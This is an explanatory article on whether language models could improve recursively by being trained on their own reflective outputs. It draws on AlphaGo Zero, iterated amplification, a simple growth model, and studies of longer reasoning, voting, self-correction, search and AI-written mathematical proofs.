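# Recursive self-improvement by training language models on their own reflective outputs

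## The proposed loop and its precedents

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that an AI system could help produce a better version of itself, which could then do the same. One proposed method relies on little more than a language model's own writing. Language models often answer better when they can work through a problem at length than when they must answer immediately. Developers could collect the better answers and train the next model to give them immediately. That model would start from a higher level, so its worked-through answers might be better still, and developers could collect those to train the model after it.

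A *quick answer* is one a model gives with little or no thinking time, the computation between the question and the answer. Most thinking time usually goes into a *trace*, the written reasoning that leads to the answer. A *reflective output* is an answer produced with far more computation, through long reasoning, many attempts, revision or search. *Amplification* is any procedure that uses this extra computation to get better outputs from a model without changing the model. *Distillation* is training a model to give directly what amplification needed more computation to produce. One *round* of the loop consists of amplifying, selecting the outputs worth keeping, building training data from them and training on that data. The *verifier* does the selecting, and it may be a proof checker, a test suite, a learned judge or simple agreement among samples.

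In this loop, the model contributes only text and the training method stays the same. The loop is therefore narrower than having AI systems write code or run research for their successors, which could change anything from the chips to the training method.

### Learning from human text, and the ceiling this suggests

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, developers split an enormous body of text (the pretraining corpus) into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After a great many of these adjustments, the network can continue almost any text plausibly.

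Finetuning trains a pretrained network further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as example conversations or solved problems. Developers can also use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

A language model writes one token at a time, running the network once for each token. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who has written on the long-run effects of AI, explained in a December 2023 essay that a single run has plenty of room for something like recall, which is how most people know that 3 × 7 = 21, but very little for following a procedure, which most people need for long division. Even a strong model should therefore fail if it must immediately state the remainder when a 352-digit number is divided by a 219-digit one. Over many runs, each of which reads what the earlier ones wrote, the model can carry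 out the procedure, so the same weights can give a bad quick answer and a good reflective one.

In the essay, Cotton-Barratt also expected that if a model has only learned to predict text, its progress from more data and a larger network would slow somewhere near the best human performance. Such a model gets its abilities by emulating what people write. More data and a larger network bring it closer to the true distribution of human writing, but they don't change that distribution. He therefore thinks these models are an exception to the common argument that, because nothing is special about the human level, a system that approaches it quickly will pass it just as quickly.

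*LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* makes the point with a thought experiment ("foom" is slang for a sudden runaway growth in machine intelligence). Suppose a network were large enough to simulate, in a single run, a person with an IQ of 1,000. After ordinary pretraining it would never do so, because nobody with an IQ of 1,000, or even much over 200, has written anything for it to learn from. IQ is a shaky unit at that range, as the essay notes, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. The essay allows for one kind of superhuman output. Scientific papers and encyclopaedia articles record the work of groups who argued and redrafted for months, and a big enough model could write text of that quality in one draft. That ability would be valuable, but it would have an upper limit.

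Some months before Cotton-Barratt's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) had made an opposing argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, that predicting text is harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Whoever made the list could pick 89 and 97 and multiply them, but a predictor that has seen only 8,633 must find the factors, which is a famously hard problem for large primes. Similarly, scientists writing a results section report what their experiment showed, while a predictor would have to foresee it. A predictor must also work out which mistakes a writer will make. The training objective therefore keeps rewarding extra ability well past the human level.

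This seems right as a claim about the objective, and even some of the critics who replied to the post agree. One of them distinguished two claims that the post treats as one. The examples establish that the training *task* is prediction, but not that the finished models are predictors rather than imitators, because a task can reward an ability that training never produces. For example, a network with a fixed amount of arithmetic per token won't factor large numbers, however much the objective would reward it.

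A model also doesn't necessarily write everything it could predict. If someone asked it to continue a mediocre chemist's notes, a model that could foresee every mistake the chemist would make would write those mistakes. Yudkowsky makes this distinction himself, using the example of an actress who plays a character's errors without being prone to them. When a reader put the predictor argument to Cotton-Barratt, he restated his claim in a form that the argument doesn't refute. He said that naive scaling departs from its trend near human level because the mechanism behind the trend stops working there, and that further progress needs other mechanisms, which are probably somewhat slower.

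A contributor to the discussion of *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* took a position between these two. They expected at least some limit on a model that only predicts text, without amplification or reinforcement learning, but not necessarily at the level of any one writer. Because people make errors at random, the most likely continuation of a text may be the correct one even where no individual would find it every time. A model that reliably picks that continuation would then outperform each of the people it learned from.

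So the ceiling is soft, and its height is uncertain. A later reviewer of Yudkowsky's post called the question academic by 2024, since developers were by then training on synthetic data (text written by models) and with reinforcement learning. That is fair for pure imitation, but the argument then depends on those other methods, and the one that concerns Cotton-Barratt here is reflection.

### Reflection-based takeoff

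Cotton-Barratt starts from the observation that people's slow answers are often better than their snap judgments, but people seldom have time to give them. It is easy to give a language model that time. If its quick answers are about as good as a person's, its reflective outputs could be better than a person's. He cautions that if reflection were the only source of improvement, the gain might stop at what groups of people could do by working slowly and carefully.

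A takeoff requires performance that keeps rising, almost without limit, as thinking time grows. Some improvement with extra thinking is not enough. The models of 2023 already showed that, since they did better when users prompted them to reason aloud or took a vote over several attempts. A hypothetical model that solves 40% of a set of problems immediately, 60% after ten minutes and 61% after ten hours would also improve with thinking time, but it would fail the stronger test because its performance levels off. Cotton-Barratt thought that humanity as a whole probably passes the stronger test, given how much further people have got after centuries of accumulated thought, and that the language models of 2023 probably did not.

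Passing it would still not make the improvement recursive. A model that answers a hard question brilliantly after a week of computation still has the same weights, so the next hard question will take another week. The improvement becomes recursive when developers train a model to approximate the outputs, and Cotton-Barratt named two ways to do that. They can finetune an existing model on the reflective outputs, or they can have the model write whole new text corpora, which would represent a level of intelligence modestly above the human one, and pretrain on those. The second method directly answers the ceiling argument because it raises the target that imitation approaches.

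The process then repeats. The new model's quick answers resemble the old model's reflective outputs, and its own reflection starts from there. He hopes that a model with smarter quick answers will reflect more effectively and so produce still smarter answers. The earlier steps don't guarantee this. A better model might have less left to gain from thinking, or its remaining errors might be ones that more thinking can't correct.

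He called this process "the slow, boring path to superintelligence", but after roughly estimating the cost of each new corpus, he came to believe it could go quickly once it worked. He also thought a takeoff was more likely to involve several mechanisms than this one alone.

*LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* is more sceptical but describes the same step. By what it calls a generous guess, a model could extrapolate from human writing to an IQ of about 240. To go further, models at that level would have to write something on the scale of a new internet for their successors to learn from. The two essays therefore agree on what the loop would have to do, and their main disagreement is about how fast it could go.

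### AlphaGo Zero

A loop of this shape had already worked in the board game Go before either essay appeared. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and compete for territory. In October 2017, the AI company DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the game with no human examples. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, explains how it works.

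The system is built around a neural network that takes in a board position and outputs a probability *p* for each move and an estimate *v* of the current player's chance of winning. The quick answer is the move with the highest *p*, chosen without lookahead.

Amplification comes from Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations selectively. For each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts from the current position and, at each step, follows the move with the highest value of *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. *U* is a bonus that grows with the network's probability for the move and shrinks each time the search tries it, so the search tries the network's preferred moves early but keeps returning to them only if their evaluations are good. When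 a simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network evaluates it once, and the program updates *Q* for every move along the way. After the last simulation, the program uses the number of visits to each candidate move to calculate a new set of move probabilities, *π*.

For distillation, the program plays games against itself and chooses every move by search. It stores each position with the search probabilities *π* and the eventual winner *z* (+1 or −1, from the point of view of the player to move). Training then adjusts the weights to make this quantity small:

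(z − v)² − Σ π log p + a small penalty on large weights

The squared term pulls the network's evaluation towards the actual result of the game. The sum is best when the network's probabilities match those of the search. After training, the network can propose moves without searching that are closer to those the search found with 1,600 simulations. The search then uses the improved network to find even better moves, which become the next training targets.

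Silver and colleagues also guarded against bad training rounds. A newly trained network took over generating games only if, using search, it beat the best network so far in more than 55% of 400 games.

The program began with random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, by 100–0. A larger network then trained for 40 days on 29 million games. Its creators rated the larger network against earlier programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means roughly a 75% chance of winning.

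| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master (began from human games; beat top professionals 60–0 online) | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion in 2015) | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone, without search | 3,055 |

Without search, the network came within 90 rating points of AlphaGo Fan, which used search and 176 graphics processors. All of the network's ability came from the loop, so distillation clearly worked.

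Yet search still added 2,130 points at the end of training. *Truth From Zero* (2017), a commentary on DeepMind's game programs, puts the rating of 5,185 more than 1,500 points above the best human players. That places those players below 3,700, which fits with AlphaGo Lee's victory at 3,739, and probably leaves the bare network several hundred points behind them. Ratings from a tournament among programs don't transfer exactly to people, and the tournament allowed five seconds of search per move where training had used 0.4. Even so, forty days of distillation gave superhuman play only while the search was running. The ratings therefore don't support citing AlphaGo Zero as proof that quick answers can become superhuman in this way.

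The experiment also bears on the imitation ceiling. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught network did, but it was the weaker player, and the self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours. In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attributed the program's strength to its being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Silver and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, have since argued for a general version of the idea. *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* (Crouse, 2025) reports their proposal that AI agents should next learn from their own experience of the world, as a path to superhuman intelligence.

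### What Go supplies

Silver and colleagues qualify the phrase "without human knowledge" by listing what they built into AlphaGo Zero. The program has the exact rules of Go, so it can compute which position follows from any move, any number of moves ahead, without interacting with the outside world. Every game ends within 722 moves, and a fixed procedure scores the final position.

The scoring provides a check on the network's errors. The network might come to overrate some kind of position, and a search that relied on its evaluations would inherit the mistake. But each game is played to the end, and the result enters the training data regardless of what the network predicted. A commenter on Paul Christiano's essay *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) added that this signal is available from the start of training, since somebody wins a game of Go even when both sides play at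 random. The same network can also play both sides, so the program contains its own environment and always faces an opponent of exactly its own strength.

Most language tasks lack the fixed rules and automatic scoring of games. No rule determines what follows if a government adopts a policy proposal, and no procedure scores a finished essay. If a model reasons at length about a historical question and confidently reaches a wrong answer, it receives no signal equivalent to losing a game. Even a game between two beginners produces a winner they can learn from, but two incoherent essays on the same topic do not.

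The loop might work in fields where outputs can be checked automatically. A program can check a sufficiently detailed mathematical proof, and tests can check small pieces of software. In a postscript, *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* concedes that automatically generated training data might take models far past human level in such fields. The essay doubts that enough other fields can provide feedback that is as fast and reliable. In laboratory science, for instance, experiments can test claims, but they are slow and expensive.

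### Expert iteration and iterated amplification

AlphaGo Zero is an example of expert iteration, which Anthony and colleagues named in 2017. A fast learner proposes actions, a slower expert improves on them by combining the learner with search, and the learner trains to imitate the expert. The method has worked well in Hex, chess, shogi and Go. The search needs an external objective, such as winning.

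Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, wanted to know how much of the scheme would work without that objective. In a 2017 essay published the day after DeepMind's announcement, he described AlphaGo Zero as an example of what he called iterated capability amplification. This method calls a weak policy many times to reach a more intelligent judgment, trains the policy to produce that judgment directly, and repeats. In Go, the policy is the network and the many calls are the tree search. He suggested that in other settings the policy might answer questions, using the calls to break a question into parts and answer each one, or it might repeatedly update a kind of workspace to "think longer" about an issue. This last idea resembles Cotton-Barratt's loop from six years earlier. Christiano was mainly interested in safety because he hoped that such a procedure could make a system more capable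 without corrupting its aims.

A year later, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a full training method involving a human expert H and a model X. To answer a question, H poses a fixed number of subquestions, one at a time. A copy of X answers each, and H combines the results into a final answer. Amplify^H(X) denotes this team of H and several copies of X, and X is trained to predict the team's answers.

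X starts by answering at random, so H gets no useful help and can answer only the easiest questions, which X then learns to answer. H can now rely on X for the easy parts of slightly harder questions, and X learns to answer those next. To save human time, a second model learns to imitate how H splits questions and takes over most of that work. If all goes well, X ends up approximating what an exponentially large team of copies of H could work out together.

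OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network. Nobody can judge the whole defence at once, but a person can divide the problem into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and the interaction of the two, and keep dividing until the question is whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The post says that iterated amplification builds a training signal from scratch, whereas expert iteration reinforces one that already exists.

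Christiano and colleagues ran modest experiments on five puzzles with known solutions, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 links. A hand-written rule replaced the human and supplied only the way to decompose each question, for example by splitting a long path into two shorter ones. The model trained on answers from its own amplified attempts and was never given the correct answers to full questions. It learned all five tasks almost as fast as a comparison model trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed only tens of thousands of example decompositions, while the comparison model needed tens of millions of solved problems.

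This is decent evidence that a loop can stay stable without an outside judge, even though the targets change as the model does. However, it comes from puzzles in which the decomposition was correct by construction. If every split is valid and the smallest pieces are easy, correct answers to large questions follow. The paper explicitly leaves open whether people can split up real problems this way, let alone whether a language model can do it unaided. In the reflective loop, the model usually has to do H's job too, so a flaw in how it divides up a problem or weighs the parts goes into the training data, and nobody is in a position to notice.

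### The loop as a formula

All of these schemes fit one line of arithmetic:

s(t+1) = s(t) + f × a(s(t))

Here s(t) is the skill of the model's quick answers after t rounds, a is the gain that amplification adds for a model of that skill, and f is the share of that gain that distillation keeps. In AlphaGo Zero's final tournament, s was 3,055 and a was 2,130.

Suppose f is 0.5 and amplification adds a = 100 points in the first round, so the quick answers improve by 50. Later gains depend on how a changes as the model improves. If a stays constant, every round adds another 50. If a halves each round, the gains are 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, and their total approaches 100 but never exceeds it. If a grows by 20% each round, the gains are 50, 60, 72 and keep rising.

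| Total gain in quick answers after | a constant | a halves | a grows by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 rounds | 100 | 75 | 110 |
| 3 rounds | 150 | 87.5 | 182 |
| 5 rounds | 250 | 96.9 | 372 |
| 10 rounds | 500 | 99.9 | 1,298 |

Results from one round of training can't distinguish the three possible futures, and after two rounds the differences are still too small for many tests to detect over their noise. If a report shows that a model improved after training once on its own reflective outputs, any of the three could still follow.

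The halving case can arise from a fixed limit on the level thinking can reach. Suppose that thinking can lift the model at most 100 points above where it started, however long it thinks. After one round the quick answers have covered half the distance, so amplification has only 50 points left to add, and after the next round 25. With better distillation, at an f of 0.9, the total would approach the same 100 points in fewer rounds. This illustrates Cotton-Barratt's threshold. If returns to thinking time run out at a level that doesn't rise with the model's skill, the loop stops improving the model at that level too.

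The gain from amplification grows from round to round only if added skill makes amplification more effective. With f at 0.5, a gain of 100 points adds 50 points of skill. For the next gain to be 20% larger, each of those 50 points must add 0.4 points to it. The quality of distillation matters here because it sets the growth rate. If f were 0.25, the same feedback would make the gain grow by 10% a round.

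A loop may plateau because it only does *sharpening*, making answers the model could already produce more likely without adding new ones. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of twenty, and a verifier picks out the success. After training on it, the model may solve the problem on the first try. If the model never solves a problem, there is no correct answer to train on. Researchers distinguish sharpening from new abilities using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Sharpening raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k roughly unchanged for large k.

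*Compounding* is a much stronger property. Each round makes the next round's gain at least as large as its own, and the model surpasses what the first model could have reached by sampling. Cotton-Barratt's route to superintelligence needs something close to compounding over many rounds.

The formula is a simplified bookkeeping device. A model may get better at algebra while getting worse at prose, which a single number for skill would hide. The choice of scale also matters. If a model's test score rises from 80% to 90% and then to 95%, progress looks slower when measured by score but steady when measured by error rate, which halves each time. The product f × a also need not be positive. A verifier that accepts confident errors can make the next model worse, and repeated training on model-generated text can erode rare content first and then general quality, a process known as *model collapse*.

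## Getting better answers by spending more computation

Each round of the loop begins with amplification, and distillation can pass on only the improvements that amplification produces. Developers can have a model reason at greater length, sample many answers and take a vote or keep the best one, have it criticise and revise its own work, search through partial solutions, or run several copies that read one another's answers. The extra computation does something different in each method, so it stops helping at different points.

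### Longer reasoning

A longer trace gives the model more steps to calculate with and somewhere to keep intermediate results. The model can try an approach and start again if it runs into a contradiction. Many developers now let users set a reasoning effort, which controls roughly how long a model reasons before it answers.

On many problems, more thinking stops helping early. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reports tests of six open models on four groups of benchmarks. The models wrote an average of 8,281 tokens of thinking per problem and got about 72% of the problems right. The researchers made the models answer at intermediate points to find where accuracy peaked. On average, 64.3% of the thinking came after the peak. Most of this extra thinking left accuracy unchanged, but where accuracy did change, losses became more common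 relative to gains as the thinking got longer.

A similar method can show whether further reasoning moves a model from a correct answer to a wrong one. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, split each trace at its line breaks and, after every step, added a fixed ending that forced an immediate answer. They call it harmful overthinking when a model finishes with a wrong answer but would have answered correctly at an earlier step. One model, MM-Eureka, scored 38.6% without reasoning on MathVerse, a set of mathematical problems with diagrams, and 48.2% with its usual reasoning. It would have scored 59.5% if it had stopped at the first correct step.

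Nobody can gain those 11 points in practice, because finding the right place to stop requires the answer key. The measure also overstates the possible gain, because it counts a model that wavers between two answers as having found the right one. Caldarella and colleagues reply that lucky guesses should be most common in multiple-choice questions, whereas harmful overthinking was about twice as frequent when models had to write their own answers (24% against 11%). That makes pure guessing an unlikely explanation. However, common methods for stopping early cut redundant reasoning by up to half without reducing harmful overthinking.

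*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents tasks designed so that longer reasoning would lower accuracy. One prompt begins with "You have an apple and an orange", adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits you have, which is always two. Claude Opus 4's accuracy was nearly perfect with little reasoning and fell to about 85–90% with more. DeepSeek R1's fell from 70% to 30% when the prompt contained five distractions, while OpenAI's o3 was steadier. In a grade-prediction task, longer reasoning led models to abandon sensible assumptions for misleading patterns, though including a few worked examples in the prompt largely fixed this.

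The Claude Opus 4 result is stronger evidence than the R1 result that longer reasoning can lower accuracy. Claude's accuracy fell when the researchers asked for more thinking, so the extra thinking probably caused the drop. R1's large fall appeared only when they sampled five answers to each question and sorted them by length, and a model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong. Gema and colleagues also found no decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. Longer reasoning can therefore do harm, but mostly on questions that contain irrelevant material.

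Newer models still vary in how much they gain from extra computation. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested ten of them on interactive visual puzzles like the ones websites use to tell people from bots. Raising the reasoning effort helped only some of them. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest, used 319 thinking tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 used 24,015 and solved 32%. The stronger models concentrated their thinking on the hardest puzzles, while the weaker ones thought almost as long about easy puzzles as about hard ones.

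Training can also change how reasoning length affects accuracy. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), a model that answers questions about sound did much worse with longer reasoning until its developers rewarded the quality of its reasoning as well as its answers. After that, its accuracy rose with length, peaking at 77.1% with only about 35–40 tokens.

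### Voting

Voting means sampling several answers to the same question and taking the most common one. Suppose a model makes three independent attempts at a yes-or-no question and each is right with probability 0.6. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. If each attempt is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt.

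| Chance that one attempt is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 75.3% | about 98% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 24.7% | about 2% |

Voting strengthens whichever answer the model already favours, whether or not it is correct, so the gains level off. If a model takes a test of 100 yes-or-no questions and is right 70% of the time on 70 of them and 30% of the time on the other 30, single attempts will average 58 correct answers. With more votes, the score approaches 70, because the majority vote becomes right on nearly every question in the larger group and wrong on nearly every question in the smaller one. When a question has many possible answers, the correct one can win with much less than half the votes if the wrong votes are spread among the others.

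In practice, the gains from extra computation level off quickly. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 34 configurations of four amplification methods, mainly on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The main model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 64.3% when it reasoned through each question once. Voting raised this to 68.7%, and the gains stopped at around ten samples. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) found that, with the smaller Qwen3-8B, voting over 64 samples raised the average score from 50.0 to only 52.2.

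### Best of n

Best of n also samples many answers, but a verifier picks one of them, so a correct answer can be chosen even if it is rare. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of twenty, a vote will probably discard the solution, but a reliable verifier will find it 64% of the time with 20 attempts and more than 99% of the time with 100.

For hard problems, this makes best of n much more useful than voting, as long as something can recognise a correct answer. If the judge is fallible, a larger n also gives the model more chances to produce a wrong answer that the judge rates highly.

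### Critique and revision

Having a model review and correct its own answer is the kind of amplification that most resembles human reflection. Early reports were encouraging, but Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of the largest gains depended on the answer key. In those experiments, the program stopped revising as soon as an answer was correct, so the model could not change a correct answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure with and without the answer key on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

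| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time. When it did switch, it replaced a right answer with a wrong one more often than the reverse. On CommonSenseQA, the wrong options often look plausible, and asking the model to find problems may have pushed it towards one of them.

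*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) disputes this conclusion, claiming that self-correction works if the prompt is neutral and the temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, is zero. Biased prompts and higher temperatures may explain some of the lost accuracy, but Huang and colleagues had used zero temperature for two of their models and had tried prompts which said that the answer could be correct or incorrect. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K still fell from 91.5% to 88.0% after one review with such a prompt. The 2024 paper also relied heavily on a single dataset and reported no error bars.

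Repeating the review doesn't seem to help much either. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) had three small models revise their own answers ten times, in 144 sequences of arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection tasks. Without outside help, the amount of text that changed between versions fell by 55% from the early to the late rounds. In the other sequences, the model received one outside check in the third round, such as a calculation or fact. The amount of change then rose by 28% and did not die away afterwards.

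DeVilling's experiment is too weak to support the conclusion that reflection can't make progress without outside information. It measured how much the wording changed, and a model that has found the right answer should stop changing it. Accuracy on the arithmetic and code tasks is a more useful result, and it stayed level or fell slightly, though the models were small and already dated. The conclusion is also too general, since long division improves on a guess using only the question. A model can use extra computation to work out consequences of information it already has, but asking it to look again often doesn't make it do the relevant computation.

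More recent results mostly agree. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, one review raised Qwen3-8B's average score only from 50.0 to 50.1, and in one set of tests the model kept its answer 95% of the time. Wunderlich and colleagues found that repeated self-refinement scored below a single reasoned answer while using more computation. But in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), going from one review to three raised Llama-3's accuracy on cultural questions from 65.7% to 68.9%, and Gemma-2's from 72.5% to 74.6%. A debate between the two models reached 79.7%.

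One explanation is that models have trouble finding their mistakes. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) cites earlier work in which models could fix an error once shown where it was, but couldn't find it themselves. Researchers have largely adapted by using an outside signal, such as running the code or looking up a source. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that almost every new system for revising outputs uses such a signal. It also describes a study of literary translation in which revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, with smaller and less consistent gains in faithfulness to the original. This is a problem for the reflective loop, because a revised answer may look like better training data without being more accurate.

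### Tree search and teams of agents

Tree search spends computation on partial solutions. It generates several possible next steps, scores them, continues from the promising ones and abandons the rest, so it doesn't have to finish solutions that went wrong early. AlphaGo Zero searches this way, using the exact rules of Go and a network trained on the results of finished games. A search over written reasoning has far more possible next steps and usually has to rely on a learned judge to score them. If the judge gives an unusual but correct approach a low score, the search will drop it.

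More search is not always better. *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?* (2026) tested 36 fixed configurations with a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of mathematical problems. The one that used the most computation was a beam search, which keeps a limited number of the best partial solutions at each stage. It solved 81.4% of the problems. Another method solved just as many with less computation, using a judge of individual steps to adjust its effort to each problem.

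Several copies of a model can also work in parallel and use one another's answers. In a *debate*, each copy revises its answer over several rounds after reading the others' answers. In a *mixture of agents*, the copies are arranged in layers. The first layer writes answers, each later layer combines the answers from the layer before it, and a single copy then writes the final answer. Both methods draw on varied answers, as sampling many times does, and also allow some successive revision.

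Wunderlich and colleagues' best results came from these arrangements:

| Method | Best accuracy on MMLU-Pro | Gain over one reasoned answer |
|---|---|---|
| One reasoned answer | 64.3% | – |
| Voting, 10 samples | 68.7% | 4.4 points |
| Debate, 4 agents and 2 rounds | 70.0% | 5.7 points |
| Mixture of agents, 5 models and 4 layers | 71.4% | 7.1 points |

The peak gain of 7.1 points took about 20 times the computation of a single reasoned answer. Debate got worse with more than four agents, and extra rounds did not reliably help. The mixture of agents was still improving at the largest size tested, so its limit is unknown. With 1,000 questions, chance typically moves a score near 70% by about 1.4 points, so the difference between debate and voting is weak evidence that one is better than the other.

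Huang and colleagues had instead found that voting beat debate on GSM8K with GPT-3.5, scoring 88.2% against 83.0% when each method could use nine responses. They suggested that debate is mostly a form of voting in which the models count the votes. That seems plausible for copies of one model, which make similar mistakes, although the later results for mixtures of agents suggest that combining answers can have some benefit beyond voting.

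The extra computation helped most on difficult questions. On those that Llama solved less than a quarter of the time, using 15–20 times the computation raised accuracy from 8.4% to 17.4%, compared with a rise from 94.4% to 96.6% on easy questions.

### Whether any reflective outputs are superhuman

Open mathematical problems are a good test of whether a model can produce anything better than people can, which a higher multiple-choice score doesn't show. Nobody has published a solution to copy, and a program can check a proof written in Lean, a formal language for mathematics.

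Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and importance. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time, and had to submit a proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

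Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different software around the model. Across all attempts, it solved five.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

This is best of n with a reliable verifier. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so repeated attempts at them didn't help. Every solution to the other three cost more than $300, which suggests that the larger budgets mattered at least as much as the repeated attempts. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original test, and 63 problems remained unsolved. The extra attempts didn't follow a fixed protocol, so they give only a rough idea of how much more computation helps.

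OpenAI's own results are far more extensive but harder to assess. On 6 October 2026, it published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, so these are reflective outputs.

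Many of the proofs have Lean versions, but an OpenAI representative said about half the results were released without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. An independent advisory group of mathematicians said the release included solutions to "hundreds" of open questions, but the group did not endorse them. Some of the papers are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recalls a senior colleague who found one paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately.

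Some of the claims in OpenAI's release have outside support. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of its 68 problems as solved and credited the release with many of those solutions. The most famous claims had much less support in October. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open question in theoretical computer science. International Business Times reported that mathematicians had not confirmed the proof.

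A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* reports that roughly 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours and that OpenAI produced a Lean version of the proof. If the proof holds, it is an extreme example of what parallel agents can do, though there is a dispute over how much of it came from the model. Scientific American reports that the method resembled one that two mathematicians were already using, and that one of them alleged OpenAI had adopted it after hearing of their progress. OpenAI denies this.

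Claims like these also need a check for novelty, which Lean can't provide. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that in October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, when it had found existing solutions that Bloom had missed. The number of failed attempts matters too. When OpenAI presented ten new results in August 2026 and said each had cost less than $2,000, Willison (2026) pointed out that it hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

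Epoch AI's five solutions avoid most of these difficulties, because an outside organisation ran the attempts, reported the failures and checked the proofs by machine. They show that a model with enough computation can sometimes solve problems that no person had solved. It is less clear whether this counts as superhuman intelligence. Scientific American attributes another of Astra's results to "superhuman patience" in assembling known ideas, since its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. This distinction may not matter much for the reflective loop, because a proof that took great patience to find is still a better training target than anything the model could write immediately.

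### Cotton-Barratt's threshold

Voting can't meet Cotton-Barratt's requirement of almost unlimited gains from thinking time, because it can do no better than the answers the model already favours. Best of n with a proof checker can eventually solve any problem that the model has some chance of solving, but it may need an impractical number of attempts. A one-in-twenty chance needs 14 attempts for even odds of success, while a one-in-a-million chance needs almost 700,000. Epoch AI spent a total of about eleven times the cost of its original test, and the number of solved problems rose from two to five.

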